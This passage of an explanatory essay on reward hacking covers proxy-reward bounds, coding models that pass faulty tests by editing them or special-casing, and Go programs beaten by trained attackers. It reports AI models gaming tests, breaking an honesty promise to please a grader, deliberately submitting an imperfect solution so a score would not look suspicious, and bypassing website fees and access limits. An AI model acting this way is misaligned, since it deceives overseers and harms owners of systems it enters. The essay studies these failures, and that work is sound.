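| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato plants | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

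Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than its reference policy, while every policy trained with the chi-squared penalty did better. In traffic and diabetes, the penalized policies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator they achieved only 11%, presumably because training that keeps a policy close to ordinary behaviour can't find a much better one.

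These results are somewhat better than a designer should expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. They didn't train the language model on its true reward because they found that this reward could also be hacked with enough optimization.

### Training against the worst true reward

The penalty in *Correlated Proxies* comes from a lower bound that could be tighter. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead apply the max-min rule, looking for the policy with the best worst-case result across all true rewards that have correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy.

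The least favourable of these rewards has a simple form. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The true reward is then *r* times the proxy plus √(1 − *r*²) times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The new policy's departure from the reference policy also has two parts. One follows the proxy and has size *g*, and by Pythagoras's theorem the rest has size √(χ² − *g*²). The worst case is that the unknown part of the reward is lowest exactly where the rest of the departure has increased the policy's visits. This gives

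true gain ≥ *rg* − √(1 − *r*²) √(χ² − *g*²).

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, the bound is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × √0.75, or about −0.12, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy. If the same proxy gain comes with a divergence of only 0.5, the bound is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5, or +0.1, so the policy must be better than the reference. The table compares the two bounds.

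| Chi-squared divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 4.00 | −0.88 | −0.76 |

Liu and colleagues' max-min bound is higher than the other except where both are zero. Both cross zero at the same point, when χ² equals *g*²/(1 − *r*²), so a designer can't declare any more policies safe with the max-min bound than with the other. But it gives a better estimate of the guaranteed gain or the possible loss, and so leads training toward different policies.

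Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments. The first three numeric columns in the next table show true rewards. The last shows the max-min policy's worst-case score at the correlation assumed in training, in standard deviations above or below the reference policy. The reference policies' scores differ from those in *Correlated Proxies*, so only comparisons within the table are safe.

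| Environment | Reference policy | Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Max-min | Worst case for max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −63 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −1.7 |
| Tomato plants | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.4 |

The language model's true reward was 15.97 under the reference policy, 16.51 with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and 16.32 with max-min training. Robustness therefore reduced the improvement over the reference policy by between a quarter and about a third in traffic, tomato watering and the language model. In the other two environments, max-min training did slightly better on the true reward as well.

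The worst-case scores improved much more. With the penalty its theory assigns to the same correlation, the older method had a worst-case score of about −51,000 in traffic and −255 in diabetes, compared with −268 and −1.7 for max-min training. But Liu and colleagues note that this rule covers only a narrow range of penalties, so a better-tuned version might have done better. They also sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The max-min policy had the highest average score and lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

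The negative numbers in the last column are still surprising. The reference policy's worst-case score is exactly zero by definition, because every permitted true reward gives it the same average, so an exact solution to the max-min problem could never score below zero. Training fell short of its objective, perhaps because it had to estimate the divergence, and a designer who cared only about the guarantee should have kept the reference policy. In practice that would have been a mistake, since every policy in the max-min column earned more true reward than the reference policy. The actual true rewards were far more favorable to these policies than the worst ones consistent with the correlation.

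Results also depended heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies at nine assumed correlations, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of the four environments in the table. Only 13 of the 36 policies earned more true reward on average than the reference policy, and in traffic only two of the nine did. The older method, with penalties matched to the same correlations, beat the reference policy in 15 of 36 cases. Liu and colleagues chose among their policies by worst-case score, which at least doesn't require knowing the true reward.

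Knowing more about the true reward can make the worst case less extreme. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. It scored −675 in traffic, close to the older method's score, and −9.9 in the pandemic simulator, the best of any method. Its worst-case advantage shrank when the evaluation included features not used in training.

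### Where the reference policy never goes

Neither bound applies if the new policy does something the reference policy never does, in which case the chi-squared divergence is infinite. The correlation is an average over the reference policy's behaviour, so it contains no information about anything outside that behaviour. If human drivers never stop on an on-ramp for an hour, we can't tell from the data whether doing so is harmless or disastrous, and an adversary may assign it any value.

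Very rare behaviour is almost as dangerous. Suppose the reference policy causes a certain accident once in a million steps. The accident is so rare that it could be 600 standard deviations worse than average without reducing the correlation below 0.8. If training makes it happen once in 100 steps, the average loss is six standard deviations per step, even though the proxy may have been an excellent measure of everything the designer had seen.

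In principle, the penalty keeps the policy away from such behaviour, because the ratio of visits becomes enormous there. In most environments, however, nobody can calculate that ratio exactly, so both methods train a second neural network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and derive the ratio from its output. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so policies still reached states that the reference policy never visited. More training reduced the problem. Their theoretical bound on the network's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

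Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories with unvisited states from their worst-case scores and reported separately how often such trajectories occurred. In traffic, the max-min policy never reached an unvisited state in the sample. In the pandemic and diabetes simulators, the network detected no unvisited states for any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed them. The worst-case scores in those two simulators are therefore guarantees only for trajectories that stay within visited states, and it is unverified that the policies stay there.

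### Heavy-tailed errors

As described earlier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the effect of strong optimization depends on how often a proxy is wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty can protect against such errors. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*, and otherwise light-tailed.

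If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost as before but rarely produces an output with an enormous error. For example, suppose the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A policy can raise its average proxy reward by at least 1 if it produces errors above *t* once in every *t* outputs. The KL divergence is about 0.013 for *t* = 1,000 and about 0.00003 for *t* = 1,000,000. If the probability is instead *e*⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, the same change has a divergence of about 1 however large *t* is, so the KL penalty limits it.

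Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little misleading, because the resulting policy is about as good as the original one. It is catastrophic only in that all the apparent improvement is error. They prove only that such policies exist and score well. Whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds, and Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty on KL divergence would more likely let both the reward and the divergence grow.

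Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, a designer can make the expected true value as high as desired by gradually weakening the KL penalty. Light-tailed errors are not enough without independence. In the example with 1,000 outputs, every error was bounded and therefore light-tailed, but a full search still chose the exploit, which had a large error and a low true value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models probably violate independence.

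A chi-squared penalty does better against the heavy-tailed error in the example. The same policies have chi-squared divergences of about 1,000 and 1,000,000, so the penalty grows as the errors become more extreme. But this works because the error has finite variance. If the probability of exceeding *t* fell more slowly than 1/*t*², the variance would be infinite, the correlation would be undefined and the chi-squared penalty could also fail. Another remedy is to cap the proxy's scores, which removes the tail but leaves errors below the cap.

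Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and seven billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores on the chatbot's texts and the smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random tokens were light-tailed.

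Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that output the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Choosing the best of 1.7 million ordinary outputs would produce about the same divergence and raise the average reward far more.

This is reassuring about those two models, but it doesn't show that other reward models have light tails. The measurements are of the proxy's scores, not its errors, which nobody can observe without the true reward. A stronger search might also find sequences that the original search missed. Kwa and colleagues note that heavy-tailed distributions are common, so rewards based on outcomes such as money or clicks could behave differently from a reward model's scores.

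### What a designer has to estimate

A designer who relies on these bounds has to estimate how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward, how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy, and how large the proxy's rarest errors are. The gain in proxy reward is easy to measure, but it is not very informative without these estimates.

The correlation looks like the easiest of these to estimate. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining true rewards for a random sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculating a confidence interval for the correlation. With 100 such labels and a measured correlation of 0.8, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. For a proxy gain of 0.5, improvement is guaranteed up to a chi-squared divergence of 0.69 at the measured correlation and 0.51 at the lower end of the interval, so a cautious designer would use 0.51.

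But that interval assumes that the rewards are roughly normal. In the accident example, a sample of 100 steps has only a one-in-10,000 chance of including the accident. Without it, the proxy and the true reward could appear almost perfectly correlated, although the real correlation is 0.8. The designer would then relax the penalty just when it was most needed. Even the correlation depends on rare errors, and, as with the inflated measurements in the contract example, the designer can't learn from ordinary behaviour how large those errors can get. That requires knowledge of the task, such as the greatest harm a single action could do.

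The designer also needs a fairly good reference policy, since every guarantee here is relative to it. When there isn't one, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes correcting the proxy instead of staying close to ordinary behaviour. The method trains a policy on the proxy, has people compare that policy's behaviour with a mediocre reference policy's, and learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards the proxy had set too high. It then repeats the process with the corrected proxy.

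On benchmarks that include the traffic and pandemic simulators, this method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It gathers evidence about the behaviour the optimizer actually selects, which a sample from the reference policy can miss entirely. But it reveals an error only after a policy has exploited it, so it is much safer to use in a simulator than on a real highway.

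## Coding agents rewarded by tests

In programming, unit tests can serve as a proxy that takes fewer resources and is more exact than a model of human preferences. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a language model attempts many programming tasks and earns a reward whenever its code passes the tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that such checks are narrow because they cover the final answer but not how the model reached it. This challenges the common assumption that a reward resists hacking because a program computes it.

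Suppose the task is to write a function that gives the number of days in any month of any year. Three tests check February 2023, February 2024 and April 2025. All of these submissions pass:

- a function that follows the calendar's rules
- a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, which is wrong for February 2100
- a table with the three tested answers, which returns 30 for every other month
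- a command that replaces the test file with one that always reports success

Only the calendar function does what the designer wanted, but all four earn the same reward. Now suppose the test writer mistakenly entered 28 days as the expected answer for February 2024. The correct function fails that test, while a table containing the wrong answer passes, so a useless program earns a higher reward than a correct one.

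Even a few faulty tests can affect what training rewards. If 2% of tasks have a test that rejects correct code, a model that always writes correct code passes at most 98% of tasks. A model that special-cases the tests on those faulty tasks and writes correct code on the others can pass every task. The two models behave identically on 98% of tasks, so a small sample of their work might not distinguish them, but training rewards the special-casing whenever a faulty task comes up.

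### How often models game the tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses faulty tests to measure how often models cheat. Its tasks come from two existing benchmarks, one of self-contained programming problems and the other of repairs to real multi-file software projects. A language model altered the tests to contradict each task's written description. Some alterations changed one expected answer, and others added a test that conflicted with an existing one. Any program that passes must violate the description, so the pass rate is the cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

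The table gives cheating rates for two OpenAI models on tasks with conflicting tests. The models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts.

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained problems, loose instructions | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Self-contained problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Software projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Software projects, strict instructions and an option to stop | 9% | 12% |

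The loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all the tests, so special-casing a faulty test could have been an attempt to obey. But the cheating rate stayed above 85% when Zhong and colleagues removed the request to pass the tests. The strict instructions were to stop and explain if the model found a flawed test, and not to tailor code to the tests. On the original, solvable problems, the wording made no statistically significant difference to performance.

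The drop in GPT-5's cheating rate to 1% suggests that much of its cheating on the self-contained problems came from how it resolved a conflict the instructions had left open. This explains less of its cheating on the software projects, where it still cheated on more than half the tasks under strict instructions. When only one expected answer was wrong, it cheated on 76% of them. Giving the models an explicit way to hand the task back to a person greatly reduced cheating by both OpenAI models, but it had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on 50% of the projects with conflicting tests.

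Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They sometimes wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or code that returned an object that counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with. Some programs counted how often a test had called them so that they could return two different outputs for the same input.

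More capable models generally cheated more in these experiments, though not always. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's newer models improved less over its older ones. Reports on 2026 models are also mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

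Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries set for it. That comparison covers many kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how often the model games tests. Anthropic has also added impossible tasks to its own alignment tests.

Detected rates can also be too low. Zhong and colleagues asked language models to look for cheating in transcripts that the researchers knew contained it. The models caught 86–89% of the cheating on self-contained problems but only 42–65% on software projects. If monitors caught only 42–65% of cheating and raised no false alarms, the true cheating rate would be roughly one and a half to two and a half times the detected rate.

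### Stumbling on exploits or aiming at the grader

A model can game tests without any concept of a grader. If special-casing the tests happened to earn rewards during training, the model may have acquired the habit. Or it may have learned to work out what the grader checks and then do that. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the latter reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

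Cheating rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Good behaviour can't either, because a reward-seeker acts just like a model that shares the developer's aims when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether their behaviour changed.

They did this by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In a second set, the preferences are the other way round. One copy of the model trains on each set, and both copies then do the same programming tasks. If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses a given style, the measure of reward-seeking is based on the gap

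*R*(grader wants it, users don't) − *R*(users want it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model favors what the grader rewards over what users want. The documents have to describe these as conflicting, because a model trained only on what the grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing. The documents also leave out how AI systems behave, so the model has no example to copy. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of instructions because a capable model might recognize an instruction about the grader as a test.

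They checked the method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law about coding style. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little or not at all.

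In another experiment, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a programming task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
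| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and raised them almost 70-fold later. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Documents telling it that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour, even though they also described OpenAI's leadership as preferring completion.

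This is good evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, which a habit of special-casing would not explain. But the result covers only the tasks tested, and the versions of o3 without safety training may differ from the one OpenAI released. The trend also varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader.

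The method also cannot establish why a model wants the grader's approval. The model might want approval for its own sake, or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. In the second case, it would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect that goal.

Other evidence comes from what models write while they work. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Because they acted on the grader more often than they mentioned it, reading their reasoning would miss some cases. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a published report on the model's testing. In one episode, the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect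 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Given this reasoning, the model did not merely stumble on an exploit, but one transcript can't show how common such reasoning is.

Researchers can also look for signs of reward-seeking in a model's internal activity. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found signatures of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This result is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than the 5% figure, because a model could represent a grader without acting on it.

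Højmark and colleagues expect more training to increase reward-seeking, because tracking the grader works in many environments. If that is right, more varied training could strengthen reward-seeking and weaken tricks that work in only one environment.

To see why variety could have this effect, suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there has 100,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick has only 100 chances, but working out what the grader checks can still earn a reward in every attempt. Solving the task is a general strategy too, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honest work. Reward-seeking has an advantage only on tasks where the grader is wrong or where passing its checks is easier than solving the problem.

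This makes it hard to remove reward-seeking by correcting one exploit at a time. A model punished for editing test files may learn that graders check for this, but keep its general strategy of seeking reward. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

### Workarounds on real websites

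Models also work around obstacles that have nothing to do with tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
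- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

None of these actions requires an intent to harm the website's owner. A model trying to get a document may look for a way around a fee or technical limit if it gives no weight to why the restriction exists. In this respect it resembles a proxy optimizer more than an adversary. But descriptions of incidents can't establish what caused them. The model might have been pursuing a score, trying too hard to be helpful, or repeating persistence that training had rewarded. Anthropic also selected these cases because something had gone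 wrong, so they don't show how often such behavior occurs.

More serious incidents show that the outcome can be misleading evidence of motive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. So the harm was real even if Claude believed that nobody could be hurt.

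These incidents were also very rare. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access and found three, or roughly one in 47,000. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A wider scan, which began with 481 million transcripts of many kinds, found no others of similar severity. An ordinary test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have found none, so a designer with only that test would have had to estimate the danger some other way.

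### What better tests can do

The most direct way to reduce test-gaming is to improve the tests or restrict access to them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating on the impossible software projects fell almost to zero, because a model can't easily match a wrong answer it hasn't seen. However, models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks. It worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited the tests, but didn't prevent special-casing. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to extract information about hidden tests suggest that hiding tests becomes less reliable as models improve.

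New random tests are very effective against a memorized table. The calendar repeats every 400 years, or 4,800 months. Suppose a grader picks 300 of these months at random, with replacement. The table with three stored answers is right only about a third of the time, so it has practically no chance of passing. But the function that treats every fourth year as a leap year is wrong in only three of the 4,800 months, so it has an 83% chance of passing all 300 tests. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 4,800 random tests, about as many as it would take to check every month once.

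A tester who asks how the function could fail would do better to check February 2100 directly, because one well-chosen test is worth thousands of random ones. This is a small example of the security mindset. The approach catches only failures that somebody thinks of, though, and a model that searches through many programs may find one that nobody anticipated.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, mostly told by the researchers themselves. Some systems met the literal terms of a task without doing what the researchers wanted, and others got past constraints the researchers had thought secure. But the collection also includes an algorithm that designed quantum optics experiments that had seemed impossible. A designer who rejected every unfamiliar solution would lose discoveries like that along with the exploits.

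An office that uses the faulty calendar function for this year's payroll will never notice the problem, but someone who profits from a wrong date can enter February 2100 today. Random tests offer little protection against that person.

### The falling price of a guarantee

Formal verification offers a different kind of protection. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and then proves mathematically that the code satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof. The specification for the calendar function could require the answer to follow the calendar's rules for every month and year. The function with the leap-year error would then have no valid proof, even if nobody was likely to ask about February 2100.

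A proof checker also works when the proof's author is untrustworthy. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. Extra search may uncover a way to pass a test suite without solving the task, but it can only help the model find a valid proof unless the checker has a flaw. A checker is small enough for people to verify thoroughly.

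The work required used to rule this out for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. At first, language models only assisted with proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Claude could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a person as "project manager". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* concerns a far larger task, putting the theorem's proof into a form that a computer can check. The original 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. In 2024, mathematicians began a multi-year community project to formalize it, and the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng has since set out to test Claude on the same task.

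By October 2026, formally verifying ordinary software took less human effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the size of the output, an average of about one and a half million lines per library. No team could have written that much by hand for libraries whose users mostly pay nothing.

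The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes an input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem started their proofs from 239 of these entry points. Fuzzing tries only a sample of inputs, while each proof covers every input below 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all would be impossible.

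EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that these guarantees apply only to the chosen entry points, within a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantees don't cover a program that uses the library in some other way or runs on a machine that behaves differently from the model.

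This is a worst-case guarantee in the sense used for algorithms and auctions. It suits these libraries because many programs use them to read files from strangers, and an attacker can choose the file that does the most damage. The designer doesn't need to estimate how often attacks happen.

### Why a specification is still a proxy

A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it does its job. An image library that ignored every file and exited immediately would satisfy that specification. This is a minor concern for existing libraries, because people already know they do useful work. It would be a serious problem for an agent rewarded for writing new code with a no-crash proof, since the easiest program to verify would be one that did nothing.

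The same is true of the calendar function. Suppose its specification requires only that the answer be a whole number from 28 to 31. A function that always returns 30 provably satisfies this for every month and year, but it gives the wrong length for February.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often a verifier's approval proves less about a program than it appears to. They reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On one set of Python problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof that referred to a separately defined specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition, the clause that states what must be true when a function finishes. For the programs without a postcondition, Dafny had checked properties such as whether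 the code was well formed and would eventually stop, but not whether it gave the right answer.

Vempaty and colleagues don't attribute this to cheating. The method's example prompt had no postcondition, and listed expected answers that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The 1.9% figure also understates the number of useful proofs, because a programmer can write a good postcondition without referring to a separate specification. But only 5.3% of accepted programs had any postcondition, so someone who saw only the 99.1% figure would have badly misunderstood what the verifier had established.

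Their own method requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. If the tests and the software tools were correct, these programs satisfied specifications that didn't capture what the user wanted. The tests found errors that the proofs had missed, so tests are still useful when proofs are available.

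Specifications can also exclude valid inputs. *VERINA* (2025) gives an example in which a language model specified a task involving a list and a number *k*. The specification required *k* to be smaller than the number of distinct items in the list, although the two could validly be equal. Even a flawless proof based on this specification would not show how the program behaves when they are equal.

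Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a verification company, which gives them an interest in that conclusion, but the failures in *Verified but Vacuous* support it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that systems with this label can still have bugs. The intended behaviour of a payroll system may take hundreds of pages to describe, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line.

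An agent that writes both the code and the specification, and is rewarded when they match, can earn the reward by writing a weaker specification. When Vempaty and colleagues audited an early version of their method, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted didn't refer to the separate specification as intended. A person can prevent the agent from weakening the specification by setting it before the agent starts work, though the person's version may also have gaps.

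A developer can look for such gaps by turning the postcondition into a small program and running it on right and wrong answers. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. For the list 5, 3, 7, the postcondition accepts both the correct answer, 7, and a wrong one, 0, which exposes the mistake. This check can find a weak specification before anyone rewards an agent for satisfying it. But it relies on a finite list of wrong answers, so it can miss a loophole that none of them uses.

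## Superhuman Go programs beaten by trained opponents

Go lets researchers measure both how well a program usually plays and how badly it can fail. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a free program, learned the game mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses these to search ahead. It normally plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

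In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to the Korean report *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). But Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin still lost the first game heavily.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

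In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They rewarded this attacker for winning games under the ordinary rules. They trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker could also run KataGo's network on any position to help predict KataGo's replies.

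The untrained attacker would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned little, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weaker versions. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first attacker trained for the equivalent of 20 days on one graphics processor, about 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the attacker beat it in 99.9% of games by tricking it into ending the game too early. After a hand-written rule limited when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

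Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired program when that program played without search. It also won 97% of games against the original KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

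This attacker exploits KataGo's tendency to misjudge the safety of large groups of stones that form a ring. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the attacker captured such a group, often until the move before.

Amateurs beat both attackers, although KataGo beats professionals, so no single scale of playing strength can rank the attackers, amateurs and KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the second attacker's method by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, whereas Shin needed to receive two to beat a later version by ordinary play.

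A Go program's guarantee is its win rate against the opponent that does best against it. An attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's guarantee at that level of search is at most 3%. Researchers had some reason to expect better, because idealized forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Beating opponents is also the whole objective in Go, so resisting them doesn't compete with another goal.

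### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the attacker couldn't win any of 50 games against a new KataGo network that examined only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against that network when the network examined 4,096 positions per move.

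Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which built up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. This might have explained its trouble with large rings. They instead trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, until it played at about the level of the best humans.

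All three defences failed against newly trained attackers. The table gives the attackers' win rates, including one from FAR.AI's summary of the research, *Beyond the Board* (2024). FAR.AI is a nonprofit research institute that employed several of the researchers.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
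| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attackers used variations on the ring. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but programs that had learned to resist one often lost to the next. One attacker found an unrelated flaw that made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move. That attacker had used only 6% as much computing as KataGo.

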